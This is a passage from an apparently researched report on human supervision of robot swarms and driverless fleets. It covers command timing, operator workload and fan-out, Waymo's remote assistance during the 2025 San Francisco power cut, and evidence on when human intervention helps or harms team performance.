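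| | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Ground swept in target-rich regions | 1.47 m²/s | 0.98 m²/s | 1.24 m²/s |
| Commands issued | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the flock | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Delay significantly reduced both the number of targets found and the ground covered. The averages suggest that the predictive display recovered about two-thirds of the lost targets and half of the lost coverage. The researchers concluded that the display had removed the problem, and neither measure differed significantly from the missions without delay, but with 21 participants the test could easily have missed the remaining gap.

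The display was based on the assumption that each robot would keep its current heading and speed, so it would have been least accurate while the robots were still averaging their headings, which is when an operator most needs to know whether to wait.

The connectivity figures are the main evidence for neglect benevolence. Connectivity measures how well the links between neighbouring robots hold the flock together, and it falls to zero if the flock splits. Operators with a delay issued about a third fewer commands, apparently because they waited to see what each one did, and their flocks were better connected. But the operators without a delay, who sent the most commands and had the least connected flocks, found the most targets. They also had up-to-date information, which could easily have outweighed any harm from commanding too often.

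Kolling and colleagues report in their survey that operators who issued frequent commands performed worse than those who let the swarm adjust. Walker and colleagues found less clear-cut results. They sorted the data into three groups by how often operators followed a change of heading with the spacing command. The group that used it least swept less ground with at least six robots, but its flocks agreed on a heading more often. The group that used it most had better-connected flocks, but they strayed further from the intended heading. All three groups found about the same number of targets. So the experiment shows that timing affects how a flock behaves, but not that patient operators complete more of the mission.

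### Can people learn when to wait?

*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) tested timing more directly. In its task, a simulated swarm was already moving into one formation when the operator had to divert it to another. The operator chose only when to send the command, and the researchers compared that choice with the calculated best time. Operators learned to approximate the best time.

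Operators did better when the display showed the "consensus variables", the quantities on which the robots were trying to agree. This makes sense because it is hard to tell by eye what robots are doing while they change formation. Sycara points out that people recognise a flock partly because its members move in the same direction at similar speeds, and a swarm that is rearranging itself gives few such cues.

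Walker (2017) argues in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* that operators cannot know straight away when to give a command without help from the display. As with steering, a summary of the swarm can be enough. In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016), people predicted a swarm's future state as accurately from its average position and an ellipse around it as from full information. They predicted less accurately when the display showed only a few leader robots.

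Software could also suggest when to send a command. Calculating the timing exactly is demanding, because the software has to predict how long the swarm would take to settle for each possible sending time. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2018 survey, suggests a rougher estimate based on the time since the last command, how closely the robots follow the intended direction and how well they are holding together. For the density drawings described earlier, Meyer and colleagues plot the swarm's progress towards the requested distribution, which helps the operator decide when to make the next drawing. If the operator has several goals from the start, software can plan the whole sequence. *On Time-Optimal Behavior Scheduling of Robotic Swarms for Achieving Multiple Goals* (2017) describes an algorithm that chooses which behaviours to use and how long to run each,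 to visit all the goals as quickly as it can.

### Commands that cannot wait

All of these methods depend on what the operator is trying to optimise. Waiting for a swarm to settle makes sense if the aim is to reach a goal quickly or keep the robots together, but not if they are about to hit someone. An emergency stop has to go out immediately, even if it leaves the swarm scattered and the operator needs several minutes to regroup it. The same applies to an urgent ban, such as keeping robots out of the boiler room after someone smells gas.

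In the foraging experiment, "stop" was a separate command that told the robots to stop their motors, without any averaging of headings. Software that holds commands back until the best moment would also need to treat "stop" separately and send it immediately. With the delay in that experiment, the robots would still travel five metres before the operator saw a hazard and another five before the stop arrived. Even an operator who reacted instantly would be too late for any hazard less than ten metres away, so the robots must also be able to stop by themselves.

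## How many robots can one person look after?

An operator can halt a whole swarm with one command, but an operator who is freeing a stuck robot or checking its photographs can't attend to the others. Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can keep working effectively. A short calculation gives a first estimate of fan-out, but it omits limits that affected both a 2021 military exercise and Waymo's driverless taxis.

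### Four minutes alone, one minute of help

Suppose each robot works well for four minutes after the operator has dealt with it, and then needs one minute of attention. The four minutes are its neglect tolerance, also called the neglect time, and the one minute is its interaction time. While the first robot is working alone, the operator has time for four others, at a minute each, and gets back to the first just as its four minutes run out. One operator can therefore look after five robots:

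fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 4/1 + 1 = 5

Doubling the neglect time to eight minutes would raise the fan-out to nine, and so would halving the interaction time to 30 seconds.

The formula assumes that the robots are alike and don't affect each other, and that the operator never rests and switches between robots instantly. If the operator needs 20 seconds to work out what each robot has been doing, the interaction time rises to 80 seconds and the fan-out falls to four.

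It also assumes that the robots need help one at a time. Suppose the averages stay at four minutes and one minute, but both times vary at random, as in the standard queueing model of one mechanic who repairs several machines. With five robots, the operator would be busy only 80% of the time, yet on average one robot would be idle, waiting for attention. This happens because sometimes three robots need help at once and at other times none does, and the operator can't use the free time to handle later requests in advance.

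Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that fan-out, the number of robots one person can look after, varies so widely with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour that a universal number is impractical.

### How the work grows with the team

Some of an operator's work doesn't grow with the team. The density drawings described earlier took the same effort for 50 simulated robots as for ten, because one drawing directed the whole team.

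Other work grows in proportion to the number of robots. If each one gets stuck about once an hour, doubling the number of robots doubles the number of rescues.

The work of coordinating robots can grow faster than the team. If two robots have to lift a beam together and the software can't arrange it, the operator must move one into position, keep it there, bring over the other and start them both at the right moment. Robots can also get in each other's way, and the number of pairs that might do so rises steeply as the team grows. Four robots make six pairs, ten make 45, and 100 make 4,950.

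The table shows how these kinds of work add up, assuming an operator spends five minutes an hour on orders to the whole team, one minute on each robot and a tenth of a minute on each pair of robots.

| Robots | Orders to the whole team | Help for single robots | Coordination of pairs | Minutes of work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 19.5 |
| 25 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 60 |
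| 50 | 5 | 50 | 122.5 | 177.5 |

Coordination hardly matters with four robots, but with 25 it takes half of the operator's hour and leaves no time to spare. If the software did all the coordination, the same operator could manage 55 robots. If it also freed stuck robots, team size would no longer affect the operator's work.

The calculation assumes that every pair of robots is equally likely to interfere with each other. Robots spread across a city would interfere less than the calculation predicts, and robots leaving a crowded launch area would interfere more.

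### One commander and about 100 vehicles

Adams and colleagues measured the workload of the commander who used a virtual-reality headset to direct their drones and ground vehicles in the last OFFSET field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They answer "Yes!" to the question in their paper's title, which is whether one human can supervise 100 robots of different types.

The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks estimated mental, physical, listening and speaking effort from 30-second stretches of these data. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from an existing model for visual effort. They combined all five kinds of effort into a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds, and counted 60 or more as overload.

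The scores crossed the overload threshold in eight of the 12 shifts with data, but never for long. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) were in overload, which works out to just under two minutes per hour. (The paper reports 3.2%, apparently because it divides by the number of normal scores.) The average score was 47, and no score was low enough to count as underload.

The number of vehicles doesn't explain the worst moments. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a windy day when the radio network kept failing. The team had just restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to issue orders that wouldn't go through. Half an hour later, the same commander was running more than 100 simulated vehicles, and the scores mostly stayed in the normal range. But simulated vehicles can't block each other, so they were easier to manage than 100 real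 ones would have been.

The day before, distinguished visitors came to watch, and the plan was to launch all 91 real vehicles at once. During those 35 minutes, 16% of the scores were in overload, compared with 5% in the rest of the shift. A mass launch usually leaves many vehicles blocking one another, and the commander normally gives them time to clear the blockages on their own. With visitors watching, the commander stepped in earlier and sent extra orders. The highest score of the day came as the commander tried to work out which drones were still blocked, and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been disabled by the exercise's mock enemies. Later that morning, the commander spent another three and a half minutes in overload while counting active vehicles and drones that needed new batteries.

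Both commanders found picking vehicles one by one harder work than letting the software choose. One felt "red lined" when told to select only simulated drones from a launch area that also contained real ones, because a mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The same commander said "We were flying blind" about giving orders when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date. In the table's terms, the commander had to take over the work that grows with the team because the software had stopped doing it.

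The 3.1% is a rough figure for several reasons. Visual effort was always set to an average, so the scores would miss moments when the commander had far too much to look at. The threshold came from earlier work on a different task, supervising a single aircraft. The scores could also be too high, because stress raised the commanders' heart rates and so inflated the estimates of physical effort. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, well below the estimated 47.

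No single commander deployed 100 real vehicles in any measured shift. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the whole shift, but only 91 real ones were available, so at least 12 were simulated. The team set out 140 real vehicles on the last day, but two commanders shared the work.

Other people helped the commander look after the vehicles. They changed the drones' batteries, watched for hazards, ran the software that assigned tasks and walked through the launch area to put disabled drones back into play. Both commanders had worked on the system since 2017. The study shows that one expert can direct about 100 vehicles, some of them simulated, when software assigns tasks to the vehicles and a crew takes care of the hardware.

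When a second commander joined, the two divided the site between them. One reported a lower workload, but the other reported a higher one, partly because it was hard to tell whether something near the boundary resulted from their own orders or their colleague's.

### When the team grows or shrinks

The number of robots can also change during a mission, as vehicles break down or regain contact. Hunt and colleagues tested whether it matters to the operator how a team reached a given size. In two online studies with 34 people in all, participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants then reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

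The first study used between 4 and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. People generally rated their workload the same or lower after an increase than when the number hadn't changed, and the same or higher after a decrease. For example, 10 drones tended to feel easier after 8 than after 12. The number of correct answers hardly depended on the direction of the change.

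The second study used between 8 and 24 drones and changed the number by up to 16. The workload pattern still appeared with changes of four drones but faded with changes of eight or more. Changes of that size also began to affect accuracy, which fell when drones were added and rose when they were removed.

Hunt and colleagues conclude that effort lingers after the number of robots falls, and that a large change shocks people into a mental reset. They suggest adding robots gradually and removing them in large steps. But people may have based each rating on the one before. Someone who has just rated eight drones a 3 may also give ten drones a 3, while someone who has just rated 12 drones a 5 may rate ten close to 5. That would produce the same pattern without lingering effort, and the pattern would disappear once the change was too big to ignore. The researchers had also predicted that larger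 jumps would shift workload ratings further from the baseline. They describe this prediction as supported, although they found that larger jumps produced smaller shifts.

The participants watched the drones but never commanded them, so the study is weak evidence for how to run a mission. The drop in accuracy after a large increase is probably the more useful warning. If ten robots regain contact at once, the operator may be most likely to miss something just as their reports come in.

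### Seventy assistants and 3,000 taxis

Driverless taxis have a much higher ratio of vehicles to people. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars.

The ratio can be this high because the assistants don't watch the cars. A car sends a request when it encounters something ambiguous, and software passes it to a free assistant certified for that kind of request. The assistant answers and is then free to take another. About half the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in the United States. Only a senior team in the United States handles collisions and deals with the police.

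This arrangement saves attention, but as with any robot that has to ask for help, silent failures go unreported.

The staffing figure is a poor guide to how often the cars request help. Assuming each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can handle 140 a minute, enough for each of the 3,000 cars to request help once every 21 minutes. The true rate may be far lower, with assistants often idle.

Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox how often people intervene. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility replied that the companies have no standard way to count interventions, so the numbers could mislead.

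In its reply, published together with Interiano's, Waymo treats the rate as a trade secret. It does say that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved, and that the car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an assistant answers. Waymo therefore argues that the raw number of requests is not material to judging how well the car drives. That is a fair point, but the number would be very useful for judging whether 70 people are enough, especially alongside the share of requests that a car can't resolve by itself.

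In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote sessions dealt with unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. The drop suggests that software can eliminate most of one kind of request, but Motional didn't disclose the total number of sessions, so outsiders can't tell how much work this saved.

The companies were more open about latency, the time a signal takes to travel. Their typical one-way figures ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported a median of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats this difference as a safety risk. A few tenths of a second can matter in remote driving, but when a car has stopped and requested help, they matter much less than the wait for someone to answer. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", but an average can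 hide days when the wait is much longer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. But they sometimes sent requests for a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its service was small.

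According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests for confirmation spiked. The assistants fell behind, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. At a hearing in March 2026, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director said the cars had coped fairly well at first, but the trouble grew as the blackout lasted into the evening.

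Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each lasted at least two minutes. The city's transportation agency, SFCTA, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but it seems to have confused stoppages with cars. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 pm, so many must have stopped more than once.

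People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff dealing with the stalled cars called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo eventually suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The company said it did this as officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned one of Waymo's chief executives to ask for the cars' removal, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). A Waymo manager later said the company hadn't stopped sooner because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations rather than cancel trips in progress, and because the power company's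 forecasts of when power would return had been too optimistic.

Early explanations differed. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that the cars might have lost their phone connection or rejected the assistants' advice, or that Waymo might have handled the queue of requests badly. Waymo's account of a backlog best fits the last possibility but doesn't rule out the others.

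The published total of seven thousand crossings between noon and 11 pm comes to about 11 a minute, so five or six assistants could have kept up with the average even if every crossing had required a 30-second check. Something must have made the load much heavier at times. Many cars may have requested checks at once, or repeatedly at the same junction, and some checks may have taken far longer than 30 seconds. Perhaps few of the assistants on duty had the right certificate. Waymo hasn't published the numbers that would show which of these happened, and at the hearing it wouldn't say how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

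### Enough staff on average

A simple queue shows how a well-staffed service can fail. Suppose 70 assistants clear 140 requests a minute, as before, and the fleet normally sends 100. Then, for ten minutes, some shared cause pushes the rate to 250. Each minute adds 110 requests to the backlog, so after ten minutes 1,100 are waiting. The assistants need almost eight minutes to work through those before they can reach a new one. When the rate drops back to 100, they gain on the backlog by only 40 requests a minute:

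| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 550 | 3.9 minutes |
| 10, when the surge ends | 1,100 | 7.9 minutes |
| 20 | 700 | 5.0 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| 37.5 | 0 | None |

The ten-minute surge causes more than 37 minutes of delays. But over the full hour, the fleet sends an average of 125 requests a minute, fewer than the assistants can handle. A manager who looked only at the hourly average would conclude there were enough staff.

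The calculation overstates the queue because a car that is already waiting may not send another request, and 1,100 waiting cars would be more than a third of the fleet. If waiting cars sent no more requests, about 750 cars would be in the queue after ten minutes, and a new request would wait a little over five minutes.

A pool of assistants normally works well because cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a fallen branch in Phoenix or roadworks in Los Angeles. If 3,000 cars send an average of 100 requests a minute, independently of one another, the number would exceed 140 by chance in fewer than one minute in 10,000. In a power cut, the cars all meet dark traffic signals at the same time, so their requests are no longer independent and having thousands of cars doesn't even out the load.

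The cars can also make each other's problems worse. In pictures of the power cut, Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others. Suppose five are stuck in one lane behind a sixth. If the assistants answer the front car first, all six can go. The other five can't act on their answers until the lane clears, and by then those answers may be out of date. Waymo's cars normally operate independently, so the assistants can answer them in the order they ask. In a jam, somebody has to coordinate the cars, and the work can then grow faster than the number of cars. Waymo has since set up a form of triage for operational problems.

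Hiring enough assistants for the peak would be expensive. Handling the surge in the example without delay would take 125 assistants, 75 of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Rushing the answers is risky because a car can act on a wrong answer, as one Waymo did when it illegally passed a school bus. Companies can also limit the number of cars in service. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are and can take robotaxis off the road if the assistants are overstretched. Waymo also parked its fleet, but only after the backlog had built up.

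Waymo's later software change reduces the number of help requests instead. Wang reports that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark signals don't need to request help. One message replaces thousands of separate answers, and the work no longer grows with the number of cars. But the message still has to reach the cars, and the December blackout knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

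## When does a human operator make the team worse?

Waymo's assistants fell behind because too many cars needed them at once, but an operator with time to spare can also make a team worse. Operators sometimes override robots that were right, miss a failure after a long uneventful period, or accept the robots' mistakes and add their own. Whether a team is better off with an operator depends on how often the operator makes these errors compared with how often the operator rescues a mission.

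### Overriding robots that were right

In a cave, CSIRO's operators took control of robots and rolled them over. One operator told Robinson and colleagues that they had taken over because they lacked confidence in the autonomy. In one hands-off run, software steered the robots through doorways, and he thought he would probably have done more damage than it did if he had taken over. Even a successful takeover keeps the operator from other work: "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else".

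After watching the hands-off runs, both operators said they would trust the robots more, but their advice differed. One had watched hands-off teams find 13, 14 and 16 of the 16 objects, and he concluded that it was best to leave the robots alone. The other had watched teams find 15, 7 and 14, and he thought he might rely on the autonomy "a bit more" but also wanted to send a robot into the places it had missed. Each man's view fits the runs he happened to see, so the interviews are better evidence of how trust forms than of how often people should intervene.

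An operator's mood may also affect how much he intervenes. Trouble with the robots put the second operator in a bad mood before the operated run of mission 5, and he felt more inclined to intervene, though he couldn't tell whether his mood or the harder course was responsible. The operated team still found twice as many objects as the hands-off team in that mission, so a stronger urge to intervene doesn't always make the team worse.

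In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, MIT researchers Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) had operators supervise simulated air and sea vehicles that searched for targets and tracked them. Software proposed schedules, which the operator could accept, reject or change, and the researchers varied how often it prompted operators to consider a new plan. Operators who ignored the prompts and imposed rapid changes of their own increased their workload, and their vehicles performed worse, as a swarm does when it receives too many commands.

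An earlier experiment is harder to interpret. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012), six people planned drone missions with an automated planner. Their instructions encouraged them to hit the most valuable targets in the least time. By that measure, the best plans came from the version in which people couldn't change how the planner weighed its goals. But participants said afterwards that they had also considered other things, such as risk, so some of their plans may have been worse only by a measure that left those things out.

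An operator can go from helping the team to harming it without getting any worse at the job. Suppose the operator corrects 80% of the robots' wrong choices but also replaces 10% of their right choices with wrong ones.

| Wrong choices by the robots, per 100 | Corrected | Right choices spoiled | Wrong choices that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

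An operator makes the team worse when the robots' own error rate is below about 11%. With the worst robots, the operator removes eight of every 20 errors, but with the best, the same operator more than doubles the number of errors.

The table weights all errors equally, though they seldom do equal harm. The team lost about seven objects because of the stall in mission 6, while a needless waypoint might waste a minute. If each robot error the operator corrects would have done seven times as much harm as a good choice the operator spoils, the operator remains worth having until the robots' error rate drops below 2%.

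### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about what automation does to operators. Designers automate what they can, she argued, and leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

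Watching is hard because even a motivated person stops being effective after about half an hour of looking at something that hardly changes. Taking over is hard because skills fade without use, and a takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary operation. Bainbridge added that the operators of her day had often learned by running plants manually, and that their successors would not have that experience.

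*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports tests of how well people monitor automation. In a flight simulation, volunteers tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults. They also had to catch the faults the system missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to monitor the system did well even when its reliability was constant. People with other work to do move their attention away from a machine that seems predictable, so boredom isn't the whole explanation.

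*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) reports that performance suffers when an operator's workload is very high or very low, and that operators with too little to do become observers who are poorly placed to correct a failure. It also cites a study in which people preferred highly autonomous robot teammates but became less aware of what the team was doing as autonomy increased.

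Robinson and colleagues saw no sign that CSIRO's operators had become complacent. Complacency was unlikely to appear, though, because the operators were experts who knew they were in an experiment, and each mission lasted only half an hour, while a real search can last for days. Even so, during a hands-off run one operator submitted a few reports late because he had been "distracted by robots doing cool things".

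There is also evidence that people get worse at taking over manual control after working with automation. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) reviews an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people diagnosed and managed faults while also answering messages. An automated aid improved their performance on both tasks, but people who had used the highest level of automation did worse when they had to return to manual control. Manzey and colleagues recommended a medium level of automation wherever people need to keep their manual skills.

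### Agreeing with the machine

The aid in that experiment was occasionally wrong, and about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. This is over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's judgement when it doesn't deserve trust. Ignoring the aid would also have been a mistake, since it helped overall, so the participants needed to tell its good diagnoses from its bad ones.

People can over-rely on a robot even after watching it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room and then set off a smoke alarm. All 26 followed the robot's directions, although half had just seen it navigate badly. They were bystanders with no responsibility for the robot, so a trained operator might do better. However, most of the experienced viewers in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's drone study also believed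 a drone that was wrong.

Time pressure makes checking worse. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini describe a study in which airline pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they didn't use all the cues available to them.

A more accurate detector can let more errors through if its operator checks it less carefully. This matters for any system that relies on a person's approval as a safety check. CSIRO's object detectors raised so many false alarms that the operators had good reason to look at every picture. Suppose 20% of a detector's reports are wrong and a wary operator catches 90% of those errors, so 2% of all reports are errors that get through. If an improved detector is wrong only 5% of the time, but the operator trusts it and catches only half the errors, 2.5% get through.

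### Wrong answers from the operator

An autonomous robot can also fail because it acts on what a person has told it. In Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that was picking up students with its stop sign extended. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites findings from the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation as evidence against all seven companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

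Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", while Waymo wrote only that its software "can also reject" a suggestion if it deems that appropriate. The school bus case is consistent with Waymo's statement, but it shows that software able to reject advice can still accept a wrong answer.

Zoox's version would be hard for any company to honour. A car can reject guidance that conflicts with reality only if it has better information than the guidance provides. But it requests help when its own software has low confidence, so it often can't check the answers that most need checking. A car can easily refuse to drive into a wall that its sensors detect, but if it requested help with what a sign or a flashing light means, overruling the person's answer is much harder.

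Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old information. These are reasonable questions, but the office's description of the incident doesn't establish that licensing or a slow connection played a part.

People can also give robots wrong information before a mission starts. In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, Murphy describes two cases from drone teams she worked with in 2018. At the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii, a drone hovered instead of climbing to take its pictures. The pilot eventually found that the software still had an altitude limit from a flight on the US mainland. At Hurricane Michael, one squad drew a mapping area that overlapped its neighbour's, and both drones reached the overlap at the same time and height. One squad noticed and changed altitude, but nobody knows whether the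 other was aware of the danger. In both cases, the software seems to have done what people had told it.

### Do people cause half of all robot failures?

Robinson and colleagues write that human operators contribute to more than half of robot failures, but the original evidence is much narrower. If true, the claim would be a strong argument for removing the operator.

Murphy's book *Disaster Robotics* covers 34 incidents between 2001 and 2013, according to Robohub's *New book on disaster robotics* (2014). In an interview for Emergency Management's *How Robots Are Changing Disaster Response and Recovery*, Murphy said that the data from 34 disasters included 13 "terminal" failures, in which a robot failed and the mission had to be aborted. She attributed about 51% of the cases to human error.

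It isn't clear what Murphy's 51% refers to. Six of 13 failures would be 46% and seven would be 54%, so she may have been counting something else. The claim concerns a small number of failed deployments, most of them more than a decade ago. She blamed the designers rather than the operators, because the interfaces hadn't given the operators the information they needed to make a better decision.

The figure also doesn't compare robots that had operators with robots that didn't. Many disaster robots serve as a person's eyes in a place the person can't enter, so a person is involved in nearly everything they do, including many failures and most successes. To find out whether the operator made things worse, we would need to know how the robots would have done alone, and many of them couldn't have done the job at all.

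How much harm human operators appear to do depends on what counts as an error. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2024), Murphy, Manzini and Peres studied the logs of 34 drone missions after Hurricane Ian and found 51 human errors. Only three missions had none. Errors delayed or degraded the results of 27 missions and prevented four others from producing any usable results. But no human error directly caused a drone to fail, and many of the delays came from files with the wrong name or format.

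Three of the four lost missions began with a software bug that left the squad without usable data. The researchers counted these as human error because the squads didn't fly again with different software. Another analyst could have blamed the software instead. In the fourth mission, the squad forgot to switch on recording and then didn't notice that there was no data.

The logs also show that automatic flight changed the kind of error people made:

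| | Automatic flights | Manual flights |
|---|---|---|
| Missions that included them | 20 | 17 |
| Errors in configuring or controlling the drone | 4 | 12 |
| Errors in following procedures | 22 | 13 |
| All errors | 26 | 25 |

Three missions included both kinds of flight. Automation seems to have removed most drone-handling mistakes, but people still had to choose the right task, label the data and check that it was complete. The mix of flights also changed over the four days while the squads grew more tired, so automation may not explain the whole difference.

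### What the comparison with other AI shows

The broadest evidence that people can make a good machine perform worse comes from outside robotics. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together.

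On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). But they did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. An AI can therefore help its users even when it would score higher without them.

For robots, the average matters less than whether people or the AI were better at the task. Adding the AI improved on people's performance when people were better, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. One explanation is that people who know a subject well are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. The losses also came mainly in tasks that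 involved making decisions, and the combinations did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), a later trial, found a similar pattern with a newer AI, the language model GPT-4. In the trial, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources. The difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

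These results support the worry about over-intervention, but they don't apply directly to robot teams. In a typical experiment, the AI gives advice on a series of cases and a person makes every final decision. A robot operator leaves most decisions to the software and can choose when to intervene. The operator may also have information that the robots lack, such as a witness's call, while people in laboratory studies often see the same case as the AI. Finally, a stalled robot remains out of action until the problem is resolved, while a wrong answer about one hotel review doesn't affect the next review.

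CSIRO's matched runs address the question more directly, and in them the operated teams found more objects than the hands-off teams. Nobody measured a person driving all the robots by joystick, but one operator steering three or four robots at once would almost certainly have done worse. An operator and autonomy together therefore probably did better than either alone, though six pairs of runs are weak evidence. The pooled results suggest that this advantage will shrink, and perhaps reverse, for any task at which the robots become clearly better than the operator.

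### Dividing the work and calibrating trust

The usual explanation for bad results is a bad division of work. If robots are better at planning routes and people are better at reading unclear pictures, neither should do the other's job. This is plausible, but little direct evidence supports it. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. The combinations in those three did better on average than people or AI alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

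Clare and colleagues at MIT tested one such division, in which the operator told the planner which goals mattered and the planner worked out the schedule. Some operators could select only one goal at a time, while others could select any combination. Those who could combine goals changed them less often, had better situation awareness and had more attention to spare. They also rated their own performance highest, although the vehicles did not perform significantly better.

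Dividing the human work between two people may help more. Murphy cites experiments in which two responders using one robot to find a victim did nine times better than a single responder. Those experiments used one robot under close human direction, so they are weak evidence about a team that mostly runs itself. But the result is consistent with the slower picture reviews in CSIRO's runs with an operator.

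Trust calibration means matching people's trust to what the machine can do. In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2015), Clare, Cummings and Repenning tried to change operators' trust in an automated planner before simulated missions. Operators who often played video games tended to trust the planner too much. The team performed 10% better when the researchers had prepared these operators to trust it less rather than more. For them, better calibration meant more scepticism, whereas CSIRO's operators learned from their hands-off runs to be less sceptical.

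One of CSIRO's operators suggested showing new operators a hands-off run so that they learn what the robots can do. This is a good idea if trainees see both mission 12, in which the robots found everything, and mission 6, in which they ran out of tasks. Trainees who watched only mission 12 might not react when a team stalled, and those who watched only mission 6 might never leave the robots alone. Trainees should also learn what the map looked like in mission 6 shortly before the tasks ran out.

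Trainers can also cause failures on purpose. The 1993 flight simulation suggests that people watch a machine more carefully when its reliability varies, so unannounced faults in exercises should help keep operators alert. Telling people to be careful may not be enough. The squads at Hurricane Ian had all practised the data procedures in the previous year and got a paper reminder of the required format with each mission, but they still misnamed files. It would be better to have the software name them.

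Operators need separate practice at driving the robots manually. CSIRO's operators used the joystick for about two minutes per run, so they would need about 30 runs to get an hour of driving. An operator who follows the advice to leave the robots alone would drive even less, and then mainly in narrow passages where the software had failed. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

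## What must be built in so that people can still command the team?

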